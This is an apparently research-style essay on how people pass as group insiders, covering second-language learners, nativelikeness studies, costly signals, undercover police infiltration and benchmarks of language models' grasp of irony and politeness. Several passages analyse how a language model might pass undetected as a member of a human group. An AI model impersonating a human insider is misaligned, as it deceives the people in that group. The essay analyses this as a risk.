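One way to acquire social competence in a second language is to live among its speakers and talk to them. In 1978 a successful Japanese painter, who had left school at 15 and spoke almost no English, began spending part of each year in Honolulu, and in 1981 he settled there. The linguist Richard Schmidt followed his progress for five years. *The Strengths and Limitations of Acquisition* calls him W, but most linguists know him as Wes. Wes never took a class or opened his dictionary, and Schmidt never heard him ask whether a word was appropriate. Wes said "I'm only just listen", then talk, "but people understand".

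Wes's grammar hardly improved. In 1978 he never supplied the -s on verbs such as "she works" where English requires it, and in 1983 he supplied it 24 percent of the time. His use of plural endings rose from 5 to 21 percent, and his use of the regular past tense stayed at zero. Schmidt counted a feature as acquired once Wes got it right 90 percent of the time, and none of the nine features Schmidt tracked rose to that level during the five years.

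Wes was excellent company. He bantered and teased, told entertaining stories, picked up other people's topics and introduced relevant ones of his own. When he couldn't find a word, he talked around it until the other person understood. He collected whole phrases from television commercials, records and friends, and used them so freely that he often seemed fluent. In his first weeks he couldn't read a menu, so for more than a month he ordered club sandwiches, which he knew most places would have. By 1980 he could answer a waiter's opening question with "teriaki steak, medium rare, rice, salad, thousand, coffee". The list answered the questions the waiter was about to ask about cooking, side dish, starter, dressing and drink.

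Wes's case fits badly with a theory popular at the time. John Schumann had argued that adults learn a language to the degree that they grow close to the people who speak it, and had explained the poor English of a Costa Rican named Alberto largely by his social and psychological distance from Americans. Wes had hardly any such distance. He evidently learned from this closeness how to keep a conversation going, but not how to use verb endings. He could leave those out and still be understood, so the people around him had little reason to correct him and he had little reason to change.

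Wes also won a good deal of cooperation. Other people wrote his letters for him, and even his cheques. They trusted him this much even though every sentence marked him as a foreigner. He was an exceptionally outgoing man whose paintings sold well, so people may have been more patient with him than they would be with most newcomers. His case shows that someone can be accepted without passing as an insider at all, though one case can't show how often this happens.

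### What exposure, feedback and teaching each add

Many learners have the opposite profile from Wes, with good grammar and poor judgement of what to say. Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei (1998), in *Do Language Learners Recognize Pragmatic Violations?*, tested whether such learners notice the problem. They showed a video of 20 short scenes to 543 learners of English and 53 teachers in Hungary and the United States, and asked them to spot errors of grammar and appropriateness and rate how serious they were. Learners and teachers in Hungary rated the grammatical errors as more serious, while those in the United States rated the errors of appropriateness as more serious.

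The learners in America met English speakers every day, which may explain their results, but people who go abroad to study may also be keener or more able than those who stay. The teachers' ratings suggest that grading matters too, since students whose marks depend on verb endings have good reason to treat mistakes in them as serious. Niezgoda and Röver repeated the test in 2001 with Czech students in a demanding English programme. These students noticed more grammatical and pragmatic errors than a comparison group living in Hawaii, so learners can evidently develop this awareness without living abroad.

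Schauer (2006), in *Pragmatic awareness in ESL and EFL contexts*, reran the video test with 16 German students at a British university, 17 in Germany and a comparison group of 20 British people. The Germans in Britain noticed more pragmatic errors than those in Germany, and they improved significantly during their stay. That improvement is better evidence than the difference between countries because it was measured in the same people over time. Its cause is still unclear, since students abroad hear more English, see more reactions to their own, and may be taking classes. Noticing that someone in a video is too blunt is also easier than avoiding bluntness yourself when speaking under pressure.

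Explicit teaching can speed up some of this. In the 1990s Lawrence Bouton tested international students in the United States on implicatures, including answering an obvious question with an even more obvious one, such as "Is the Pope Catholic?" Students were slow to pick up these formulaic patterns just by living there, but a few hours of teaching helped a lot. Juliane House (1996) gave two groups of advanced German students the same 14-week conversation course, but explained how English conversational routines work to only one of them. That group mostly did better, but neither group became good at responding smoothly to what the other person had just said.

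These studies suggest that exposure, teaching and feedback tend to help learners in different ways. Learners pick up routines through exposure, and Wes shows how far an adult can get with them. Teaching draws their attention to patterns they have heard many times without registering, which is why a short lesson can teach them what a year of living in the country may not. Schmidt later argued that learners take in only what they notice. They learn from feedback which of their own remarks went wrong, but feedback on manners is probably the scarcest of the three. A listener who can't understand will ask again, but one who finds a remark too familiar usually says nothing and perhaps replies a little more coolly next time. The learner has to notice and interpret that coolness, which takes some of the skill they are trying to acquire.

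### Passing as a native speaker

*Passing for a native speaker* (Piller, 2002) draws on interviews with couples in cross-cultural marriages, who have about as much exposure and feedback as an adult learner can get. Of the 73 second-language users of English and German, 27 (37 percent) said they had reached a high level and passed as native in some contexts. That share is much higher than researchers usually find with tests, but it relies on self-reports. These speakers described passing as a temporary performance that depended on the setting, audience and medium, so someone might pass while buying bread but not at dinner with the in-laws.

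In *Within-speaker variation in passing for a native speaker*, 30 native speakers of English heard clips of 24 native and non-native speakers and guessed where each came from. Passing was quite common, and it varied with the conversational setting. Some learners passed as native speakers of a dialect other than the listener's, which the study treats as a step between passing as a local and not passing at all. A listener who hears something slightly off can attribute it to another region without the speaker having to explain it.

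Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam (2009), in *Age of Onset and Nativelikeness in a Second Language*, recruited 195 Spanish speakers who thought they might pass as native in Swedish and played recordings of their speech to native judges. Most of those who had started learning Swedish before the age of about 12 passed, but only a small minority of those who had started later did.

The researchers then chose 41 people whom at least six of ten judges had taken for native speakers, and gave them demanding tests of pronunciation, grammar, vocabulary and understanding speech through noise. Thirty-one had started learning the language between the ages of 1 and 11, and ten between 13 and 19. None of the ten late starters performed within the range of the native speakers, and only a few of the early starters did so on every measure. *Age of acquisition* (Bylund, Hyltenstam and Abrahamsson, 2020) gives more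 detail on one measure, the short delay before the voice starts in consonants such as p and b, which the team tested in both the learners' speech and their hearing. Sixteen of the 31 early starters fell within the native range, and none of the late starters did.

Vanhove (2016), in *Classifying second-language learners as native- or non-nativelike*, questioned the native range that Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam had set by testing 15 native speakers, because they had not checked how many other native speakers would fall inside it. Lacking the raw data, Vanhove simulated scores for 15 native speakers on 14 measures, took the range from lowest to highest on each, and then simulated 10,000 more native speakers from the same population. Only 1,048 of them scored within the range on every measure.

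If one new native speaker's score is added to the original 15, it has a 1 in 16 chance of being the lowest and a 1 in 16 chance of being the highest, so it lands inside the original range seven times in eight. Over 14 unrelated measures, the new speaker's chance of landing inside the range every time is (7/8)¹⁴, or about 15 percent.

Vanhove's criticism seriously weakens the finding that few early starters were nativelike on every measure, because many native speakers might not be either. It weakens the finding about late starters much less. Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam used the lowest native score as their cut-off, and on Vanhove's assumptions about 40 percent of new native speakers would still pass all 14 measures. Language skills also tend to go together, and Vanhove grants that the true bias may be smaller than in his simulation. More importantly, Bylund and colleagues report that none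 of the ten late starters reached the native range on a majority of ten measures. If a native speaker had a 1 in 16 chance of missing each measure, and the measures were unrelated, fewer than one native speaker in a thousand would do that badly. Such results would be more common if the measures were related, but hardly common enough to explain all ten late starters.

Some linguists also objected that anyone who lives in two languages will differ subtly from people who live in one, whatever age they started. Bylund and colleagues tested this with 80 Swedish speakers in four groups: people raised from birth with only Swedish, people raised from birth with two languages, international adoptees who had switched to Swedish, and childhood immigrants who had kept their first language. Age of acquisition made a consistent difference and bilingualism only a limited one.

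The ten late starters differed measurably from native speakers on the tests, but most of their listeners didn't notice. For passing, the test results therefore matter less than whether anyone would ever give such tests. The tests also covered language rather than manners, so they don't show whether any of these learners would have made a social mistake such as asking a new acquaintance the price of a flat.

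### What should carry over to a language model

The age effect probably shouldn't apply to a text-trained model. Researchers disagree about its cause, but the main candidates are a maturing brain and an entrenched first language, and a model has neither in the human sense. Accent doesn't matter either when everyone is typing. In *What factors predict perceived nativelikeness in long-term L2 users?*, Forsberg Lundell, Arvidsson and Jemstedt (2023) studied 62 Swedes who had lived in France for at least five years, and found that a talent for recognising sounds helped them to be taken for French. That talent would not help in a group chat. A model also doesn't share Wes's trouble with verb endings, and it has read far more restaurant orders than he ever heard.

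The gap between grammar and social judgement is more likely to carry over to language models. Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei start from the observation that learners often develop one without the other, so a model's faultless sentences are poor evidence that it knows what to say. A model should be well protected against pragmalinguistic failure, because its training text contains enormous numbers of requests and replies, with "of course" used in many tones. It should also know many sociopragmatic rules, at least for communities that write about their manners, for example in advice columns or complaints about guests. But text from elsewhere can't supply the values of D, P and R between particular people at a particular time. A written test of politeness can state these values in the question, while in a real group the model has to infer them from whatever messages it can see.

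For a model trying to pass as an insider, feedback is the most discouraging part of the comparison with learners. Tuning rewards what suits a stranger asking for help, and a model that brings those habits into a group of friends is a bit like the Russian visitor with "of course", using a form that works well at home. If it explains everything and checks that everyone has understood, it could come across as domineering, for roughly the reason Thomas gave. The friends would probably let it pass, as people do with learners, and even an open correction lasts only as long as it stays in the model's context or notes. But a model can act on an explicit correction at once, while a human learner may need months of practice. So it should do best in groups that state their rules and openly correct newcomers, as some online communities do, and worst in groups that go quiet when someone makes a mistake.

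Piller's finding should carry over to models most directly, since it concerns audiences more than learners. A model that passes in one setting may still slip in another, and its fluency will then count against it, because people excuse a halting foreigner's blunder but will read the same blunder from a fluent writer as arrogance or coldness. They may dislike the new member and refuse to lend them things without ever suspecting a machine.

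## How groups recognise members and how human impostors are exposed

Most groups test newcomers less thoroughly than Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam tested their learners of Swedish. They give the newcomer a small task and see how it goes. The anthropologist Jean Lave and the computer scientist Etienne Wenger built a theory of learning on this practice (Lave and Wenger, 1991). They discussed midwives, tailors, naval quartermasters, butchers and recovering alcoholics, and argued that newcomers learn mainly by taking minor parts in a group's real work, which they called legitimate peripheral participation. It is legitimate because members accept the newcomer's right to be there, and peripheral because little depends on what the newcomer does.

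Apprentice tailors in Liberia, whom Lave herself had studied, began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, and cut cloth only much later. An apprentice can unpick a bad hem, but a bad cut wastes the cloth. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous learn to tell the story of their own drinking partly by hearing which parts longer-standing members pick up on. Butchers' apprentices in one American supermarket learned little, because they worked at a wrapping machine where they couldn't see the skilled men cutting meat.

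Letting someone take part in a group's work is a form of trust. A master tailor who gives an apprentice a pair of trousers to hem risks having them ruined, and if the apprentice does the job well, the tailor will trust him with something more valuable next time. These jobs both teach and test the apprentice, so an impostor who does them properly gains knowledge and standing at the same time, often without having to answer questions about his past. A language model trained on a group's archive has learned from what members said to each other while they worked, but nobody has yet given it any of that work to do.

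### A language that keeps moving

Online groups leave a written record of how newcomers settle in. Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) followed members of two beer-rating sites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, from their first post to their last, using about 4.5 million reviews. The sites' language kept changing. On BeerAdvocate, for example, early reviewers wrote about a beer's "aroma", while later ones increasingly put the same remarks under "S", for smell.

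For each month the researchers built a simple statistical model of everybody's reviews, and then measured how far each review departed from it. The measure is cross-entropy:

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the review, and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the month's model assigns to each word. A low score means the review reads like typical writing for that month. Suppose the probability of "aroma" at the start of a remark about smell is 40 percent, and falls to 5 percent five years later. The word's surprise then rises from 1.3 bits to 4.3, even though a reviewer who uses it both times hasn't changed.

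That is roughly what happened to long-standing members. New members picked up the current usage and helped to spread it, in what *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, calls an innovative learning phase. Then they stopped adapting, while the group's language kept changing. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, on Kilgarriff's blog, they typically stopped about a third of the way through their time on the site, whether they stayed for one year or ten. Nobody knows on joining how long they will stay, so people who stop picking up new words early probably also tend to leave early.

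The pattern is not universal. *All Who Wander* (2015), a study of people who take part in many online communities, found that they did not drift away from a community's language, and that they kept growing closer to it on its more common topic words. Those who later left a community matched its language better than those who stayed, so sounding like a member is poor evidence of attachment to the group. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) studied an Instagram community that shared content encouraging eating disorders. It found that newcomers were ahead of older members in adopting the most extreme of the altered spellings that had spread there after a ban on certain hashtags.

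A group's language changes, so a snapshot of it goes out of date. A model whose training data ended two years ago has the vocabulary of that time, mixed with that of every earlier year in the archive. The model may also outlast the group. Beeronaut's *last round with ratebeer* (2025) reported that RateBeer was due to close on 1 February 2025. A model trained on the site's reviews could still imitate its members after that date.

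Stale language need not expose an impostor, though. On the beer sites it marked long-standing members, so it would look odd only from a new account. Recent messages in the model's context would also correct much of it, because word choice is the part of a group's manner that is easiest to see in text. Other parts are harder to copy. *Computational Sociolinguistics* describes a breast cancer forum where long-time members used the forum's jargon and a very informal style, but also showed familiarity with each other. A newcomer can learn the jargon in an evening but cannot show that familiarity without knowing the other members.

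### What a sign has to cost

If language is easy to copy, a careful group has to judge newcomers by something else. This is especially hard for criminals, who need partners but can't ask for references and may go to prison if they choose wrongly. Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010) therefore calls the Mafia a "hard case" for theories of trust. In *Codes of the Underworld*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta studied how criminals handle this problem. His opening chapter, excerpted in kottke.org's *posts about Diego Gambetta*, quotes Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who infiltrated the New York Mafia as Donnie Brasco. Pistone wrote that on the street, "everybody is suspicious of everybody else until you prove yourself." Wearing dark glasses and using the right slang isn't enough, since a policeman can do both.

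A costly signal works better. It is a sign of membership that a real member can afford to give and an impostor cannot. Reason's *Reading People's Faces*, a review of Gambetta's book, gives the example of obscene words tattooed on the eyelids. A man who expects to spend most of his life in prison, or among people who admire those who have, loses little by them. An undercover officer would have to take them home. Such a signal separates the two when

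cost to a member < benefit of acceptance < cost to an impostor

Suppose a rowing club gives boathouse keys to anyone who has turned up for enough winter mornings of repairs. A keen rower who lives nearby values the keys at £400 and puts the cost of each morning at £10. A thief also expects to make £400 from the keys, but he has to cross the county and hates the cold, so each morning costs him £60. If the club asks for ten mornings, the total cost is £100 for the rower and £600 for the thief, so only the rower turns up. Five mornings would cost the thief £300, so he would come too. Forty would cost the rower £400, so she might not bother. Any requirement from 7 to 39 mornings would deter the thief but still be worthwhile for the rower.

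The condition assumes that acceptance is worth the same to the rower and the thief. If the club buys better boats and the thief expects to gain £3,000, he will put up with up to 49 mornings, ten more than the rower will, so any requirement long enough to keep him out also drives her away. The rule also fails if somebody pays the impostor to attend. A machine faces different burdens, which do not include cold mornings.

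Groups also recognise members by shibboleths, vouching and shared history. In the Book of Judges, guards at a river crossing made fugitives say "shibboleth", and killed those who pronounced it "sibboleth". A shibboleth requires no sacrifice from members. It catches outsiders only while they don't know about the test or can't learn to pass it, so it weakens as soon as someone writes it down. The traffic-light question that colour-blind judges could ask was a shibboleth. Vouching shifts the risk to an existing member, who may suffer if the newcomer is an impostor. After the FBI revealed Pistone's identity in 1981, the Mafia killed Dominick Napolitano, a captain who had sponsored him. Shared history requires neither sacrifice nor a sponsor. Dan's friends can mention the petrol, and anyone who was in the car will know what they mean.

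Members sometimes commit to each other by sharing secrets that could ruin them. Gambetta and Przepiorka argue that this creates trust because everyone involved would be punished if the secret came out. The practice offers little protection against an impostor, who may invent secrets for a false identity.

Checking takes effort, and a group that never finds an impostor tends to stop. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models how the share of mimics in a population, the frequency of checks and a mimic's chance of passing depend on each other, with teenagers using fake identity cards as one example. A stripped-down version shows the logic. Say a teenager gains 20 if the barman serves him and loses 80 if the barman checks his card, and that a check always catches a fake. He breaks even when the barman checks a proportion q of young customers such that

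20(1 − q) = 80q

which gives q = 20 percent. A check costs the barman 1 in time and annoyance, and serving a minor costs him 50, so checking pays only when more than 1 in 50 young customers has a fake card. The two settle at about 2 percent fakes and 20 percent checks, and four fakes in five get through. If the teenager's loss rises to 180, the barman needs to check only 10 percent, the share of fakes stays at 2 percent, and nine in ten get through. Harsher punishment ends up buying the barman a quieter evening. Real groups are less calculating, but most of them have met far fewer impostors than one in fifty, and they check accordingly.

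### Passing as continuous work

Gaining entry to a group is only the first step in being accepted as a member. The sociologists who first showed this in detail were writing about people who were not impostors. In 1958 a 19-year-old woman whom Harold Garfinkel called Agnes came to the University of California, Los Angeles, to ask for surgery. Her family had raised her as a boy, but she had always considered herself female and had lived as a woman since she was 17. "Passing" usually means being taken for something one is not, which does not describe her. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), which draws on about 35 hours of conversation with her, Garfinkel used the word for the work of securing her right to live as the woman she was, when she could have lost her job and her boyfriend if she were discovered.

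Agnes could never stop this work, because almost any occasion could raise a question, such as a medical examination for a job, a day at the beach, or friends reminiscing about their girlhoods. She had to learn many things while the people around her assumed she already knew them. When her boyfriend's mother taught her to cook, for example, Agnes also learned a good deal about what people expected of a young woman. Garfinkel called her a secret apprentice. He thought that everyone does this kind of work, but that most people don't notice it because they have had so much practice and risk so little.

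She also had to satisfy her doctors. They believed that her body had developed as a woman's on its own, and would probably have refused the operation if they had known she had taken oestrogen since she was 12. Neither their interviews nor their laboratory tests uncovered this. She told them in 1966, seven years after the surgery.

Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) covers a wider range of people, including former psychiatric patients and people losing their hearing. Goffman distinguished people whose difference is already known from people whose difference could still be discovered. A woman who keeps a hospital stay private has to decide whom to tell and when, and has to watch for details that others can ignore, such as a missing year in a story about work. Her name, face and documents link the events of her life into one record, kept in acquaintances' memories and in office files, so whatever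 she tells one person has to fit what the others know.

People in her position hide a fact because others would treat them badly for it, while an infiltrator invents an identity in order to use those who trust him. Both must keep a story consistent, and the risk of exposure accumulates over time. If an infiltrator faced a 1 percent chance each week of a question that exposed him, he would have about a 7 percent chance of lasting five years.

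### A group that wanted to believe

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), reported that when no saucers came, the followers kept their faith and began recruiting eagerly. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which describes how people relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

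Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophesied date. It broke up soon afterwards, and Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to collect her in person. Not everyone thinks this refutes the theory. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly could have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened despite the failed prophecy. Kelly's evidence on the infiltration is harder to dispute, because most of it comes from the infiltrators' own notes.

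The researchers and their observers were easily accepted into Martin's group. At a meeting in November, Martin's followers sat meditating to taped music until Riecken arrived, and she introduced him as Brother Henry and asked whether he had a message. By December he thought he could have taken over the movement if he had brought a message. Liz Williams, an observer, told the Laugheads, a couple who were Martin's main supporters, that she had dreamed of a shining man saving her from a flood. She met them on 19 November and was constantly in their house by mid-December. Martin took the newcomers' mysterious arrival as independent confirmation of her prophecy. According to The Debrief, the researchers and their observers eventually made up a third of the membership.

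The group had a password, "I left my hat at home", but members practised it for boarding the saucers. One woman doubted Williams's psychic powers, and Williams regretted not having collected more inside information from the Chicago members. Her doubt was the closest thing to a real test inside the group, and it concerned facts rather than manner.

Only an outsider got Williams to admit who she was. Charles Laughead's sister was worried about his children and asked for a social worker to visit. A university psychologist came to the house, and Williams admitted being a researcher and said that senior people at the university knew about the study. One of those officials then told the psychologist to drop the matter and advised against telling Laughead that he had a spy in his home. The family never learned what the psychologist had found out.

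Riecken's influence also makes the group's behaviour hard to interpret, because an infiltrator with enough standing may help to produce the events he came to observe. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She only wrote the message that the group's goodness had averted the flood after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone.

### Officers with a job on the committee

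Left-wing groups in London in the 1970s had reason to expect undercover police, but they were often no better at spotting impostors than Martin's followers, who wanted visitors from space. From 1968 to 2008 the Special Demonstration Squad, a unit of the Metropolitan Police, placed officers in political groups under false names. The government set up a public inquiry, the Undercover Policing Inquiry, in 2015. According to its *tranche 1 interim report* (2023), the first officers had no training and no invented past, and their work differed little from their earlier work as Special Branch detectives.

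Later officers stayed for years, and the groups gave them roles. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's chapter on 1974 to 1976 describes one who joined the unit in spring 1974 and by the following January was organising the party newspaper for a Tottenham branch of the International Socialists. Another was treasurer in Paddington. A third attended the founding meeting of an anarchist branch in Kingston as one of five potential members, became a full member seven weeks later, and chaired its meetings. Small groups need someone to do the accounts, so being willing to do dull work helped these men rise. They could easily take it on because the police were paying them for their evenings.

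Strict security gave little protection. The Workers Revolutionary Party closely guarded even its large meetings, yet two undercover police officers infiltrated it. One concluded that the elaborate precautions served mainly to make the leaders look important. The party prompted the other to start attending far-right groups, in effect using an undercover officer as its own spy.

These deployments did serious harm. Some officers deceived women into long relationships, and the unit gave many officers the names of children who had died. Doughty Street Chambers' *UCPI Interim Report conclusions* records that the Inquiry found no justification for the long deployments up to 1982, either to maintain public order or to counter subversion.

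The undercover police officer known as Rick Gibson was exposed when he moved to a group that asked more questions. He had already risen to national office in the Troops Out Movement, which campaigned for British withdrawal from Northern Ireland. He then tried to join a socialist group called Big Flame, where, according to Powerbase's *Rick Gibson (alias)*, people became suspicious because he had so little political background. An activist told Novara Media, in *Spy Cops Inquiry*, that members asked him more about his past and his answers didn't make sense. They visited a relative he had mentioned in the north-east, and she had never heard of him. In 1976 they showed him "his" birth and death certificates in a pub, and he disappeared. A 2023 closing statement on the Undercover Policing Inquiry's website describes the episode as a cautionary tale that officers in the unit told for decades.

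Mark Kennedy, who worked for a later unit, lasted seven years among environmental activists as Mark Stone. The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics* recounts how his partner of six years found him out on holiday in Italy, when she came across a passport with his photograph and another name. John Dines became treasurer of London Greenpeace and lived with one of its members, Helen Steel. *Spycops* (Foot, 2026) reports her evidence to the Inquiry in June about how he had manipulated her. After Dines vanished in 1992, Steel searched for him and found in the public registers that he had used the name of a boy who died aged eight. *Pressure is mounting on an inquiry to reveal more names* (Coburg, 2017) describes how Bob Lambert left his partner and their young son in 1988, claiming that the police wanted him. His partner learned the truth from a newspaper 24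 years later.

### What gave them away

None of these men seems to have been exposed by using the wrong word or misjudging a joke. Gibson came closest to being caught by his talk, but the problem was what he said about his life, not how he said it. A document exposed Kennedy, and Dines was exposed after his absence led someone to search the records. Other officers' names came out because journalists and activists kept investigating, or because a former officer, Peter Francis, went to the press. Pistone's employer ended his operation and then told the Mafia who he was.

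Talk still mattered in Gibson's case, because people don't look up a death certificate without a reason. Big Flame had one because his account of his past was thin, and it got its proof from the relative and the registers. The Troops Out Movement could presumably have found the same certificates, but it had promoted him instead. Long acquaintance offers less protection than one might expect, since people who trust someone have no reason to check. The women whom the officers deceived were hardly at fault for this, as few people would ever ask for proof of their partner's name.

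The known cases probably exaggerate the importance of documents. An activist who found a new member slightly off and never told him anything would have defeated an infiltrator without leaving any evidence for an inquiry to find. The people whose stories reached the newspapers were also those who could prove their suspicions. Some officers, by contrast, left without anyone challenging them. One resigned from the unit because he found the work exhausting, and another's deployment ended "without incident" after about three years.

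The count of infiltrators is not yet final. In July 2026 the Home Office began consulting on whether to hold the Inquiry's next phase, which would cover how the police have operated since the scandal broke (Foot, 2026, *Campaigners fear ‘spy cops’ inquiry may be shut down*). Many of the people the officers spied on boycotted the Home Office's questionnaire and published their own report (Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, 2026, *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry*). If ministers cancel that phase, the public may not learn how groups have caught more recent infiltrators, or how many they have missed.

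## What language models understand of implied meaning, politeness and norms

The police officers who infiltrated London's left-wing groups had grown up in the same country as the people they spied on. They already knew that "that's certainly one approach" is rarely praise, and that people don't sing at job interviews. Researchers mostly test language models for this knowledge by giving them short written scenes and asking what a speaker meant, or what people would think of somebody's behaviour. Claim 2 of the worry is that a model trained on people's text learns their unwritten rules, and the results show how far that is true.

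### How a test item works

In one such scene, a programmer has accidentally wiped out most of a day's work, and a teammate sighs and tells the others, "Well, that went... great." The test-taker has to say what the teammate feels, choosing from joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 scenes like this as a benchmark for comparing models. Three American undergraduates labelled each scene. All three chose sadness for this one, so that is the official answer.

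A low score can understate a model's ability. Answering "anger" earns no more credit than answering "joy", even though "anger" probably reflects an understanding of the sarcasm and "joy" does not. On ten occasions a model answered "sarcasm", which is not on the list, and the scoring rules changed that to "disgust". Replies that the software could not read also counted as wrong, and these made up 28 percent of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step first, the software could read every reply, and the model's score rose from 19 to 24 percent.

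A high score on a multiple-choice test can overstate a model's understanding of implied meaning, because the options include the right answer, which a person in a real conversation has to think of unaided. The scene also supplies every relevant fact and few others. If most of the remarks in a test are indirect, a test-taker can do well by always rejecting the literal reading. Old items and their answers may have been in the model's training data. Test-takers also know that a remark needs interpreting, while people in a group chat have to notice this themselves.

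### Hints

Hu and colleagues (2023) compared models with people on several kinds of implied meaning. According to Chun and colleagues, the models matched people on conventional implicatures but fell behind when the meaning depended more on context. Ruis and colleagues (2023) found that how developers tune a model greatly affects how well it understands implicatures. Sravanthi and colleagues (2024) tested models on 14 tasks, and van Duijn and colleagues cite the results as evidence that models still score well below people overall.

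That verdict looks out of date for ordinary hints. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied indirect messages to chatbots, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", whose writer wants guidance but hasn't asked for it. They wrote 30 messages, and 51 people sorted them into requests for information, requests for guidance and expressions of feeling. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model several generations behind those of late 2026, gave the most common human answer for 26 of the 30. The older GPT-4 managed 22, and GPT-3.5 managed 10, no better than guessing. On the median message, 72 percent of people chose the most common answer, so GPT-4o chose it more often than a typical person did. But 30 messages is a small sample, and tuning prepares models best for requests to an assistant.

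The party game Wavelength avoids the problem of giving away the answer in a list. A player sees a clue and a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and guesses a hidden number from 0 to 100. For the clue "early winter" the number was 70, and people's guesses averaged about 76. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) compares models with people on 100 of these problems, with 40 human guesses for each. The strongest models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all well over a year older than the leading models of late 2026, guessed about as accurately as people. But their guesses varied less than people's, so a model may predict the typical answer without predicting how much people's answers differ.

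### Saying the opposite

Irony has been harder for models. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested GPT-4o and several smaller models on 520 of the items that Hu and colleagues had used. GPT-4o did worse than people on irony when given the questions alone. With a summary of Grice's theory before each question, it matched people on irony and beat them overall. In larger models, merely naming the theory raised scores by one to three percentage points.

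A summary of Grice contains nothing about any particular scene, so GPT-4o must already have had most of what it needed to recognize the irony but failed to use it. The same seemed to be true of the models that wrote up an impossible black hole when Collins and colleagues asked them to. In a group chat, only a model's standing instructions will prompt it to look for irony.

The CEI results look much worse for models at first sight. The best of the seven models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, got 25 percent of the scenes right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini got 19 percent each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 13 percent. All are at least a year older than the leading models of late 2026. Chun and colleagues compare the 25 percent with a human figure of 54 percent and conclude that models have a long way to go.

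But 54 percent is the share of scenes in which exactly two of the three students agreed, so it doesn't measure anyone's accuracy. All three agreed on 43 scenes, two agreed on 163, and each chose a different emotion on the other 94. Each scene has three pairs of students, so 292 of the 900 pairs agreed (43 × 3 + 163), or 32 percent. A fourth student would probably match the official answer somewhat more often than that, since it is usually the more popular one. Even so, the gap between models and people is likely to be much smaller than 29 points. Oddly, a 2024 model scored higher than newer and generally stronger ones, though with 300 scenes the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

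The models made some mistakes that people would not. The students agreed most often about sarcasm, but the models did worst on it, averaging 15 percent, barely better than guessing. In scenes where somebody dodges a subject, such as when a colleague answers a question about missing data by offering doughnuts, the students' agreement was close to chance, but the models averaged 21 percent.

CEI also records who has power over whom, one of the three values in Brown and Levinson's politeness formula. But the less powerful person speaks in only 22 of the 300 scenes, too few to show how well models understand an employee being careful with the boss.

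Mock politeness works much like sarcasm. In one Chinese dialogue, a man arrives late to dinner at a barbecue restaurant, and a friend exclaims that someone so busy shows the place great respect by coming. *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) tested six models on sorting 100 dialogues, including this one, into polite, impolite and mock polite. Unaided, the models classified between 72 and 86 percent correctly. Moonshot's Kimi, whose errors the researchers analysed in detail, often mistook mock politeness for real politeness, but did so less once they gave it a definition. GPT-5.1, about a year old by late 2026, scored 81 percent unaided but 70 percent when the researchers added three examples meant to help.

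The scores are hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues report no human results. Language models also wrote 40 of the dialogues, including the barbecue one, and an insult written by one model may be unusually easy for another to recognise. The researchers conclude that Chinese models do better in Chinese than American ones, but they tested only one American model, and it beat both of Alibaba's models when none of them had help.

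### Reasoning or shallow cues

Models could also be getting these answers right by noticing words and situations that usually go with them. Researchers have debated this mainly in relation to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel. Understanding a hint also requires this ability. The classic test for children is a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in the blue cupboard with his mother. While he is out, she moves it to the green one. Children are asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. In the original study, no child under four pointed to the blue cupboard, but 86 percent of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

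Van Duijn and colleagues trace how the dispute developed. Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests of this kind without being trained to. Ullman then changed small details of the stories, and the models did far worse. If the cupboards have glass doors, for instance, Maxi can see the chocolate in the green one and will look there. Shapira and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded that models' apparent theory of mind often rests on shallow rules of thumb. The standard stories are widely available online, so a model can learn that the answer is the first cupboard without learning why.

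Other researchers responded by creating new test items. ToMBench has 2,860 questions in English and Chinese, with no stories taken from the web. For ExploreToM, Sclar and colleagues (2024) used software to search for stories that models find difficult, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance on them. Further training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. This could mean that models can learn to keep track of who knows what, or that they had learned cues specific to that kind of story.

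A 2026 result slightly favours the sceptics. Gong and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both from 2025, often became less accurate on such questions when they reasoned for longer. If a model finds the answer by working through who saw what, longer reasoning should help, as it does in arithmetic. But nobody has yet explained the effect, and newer models may not show it.

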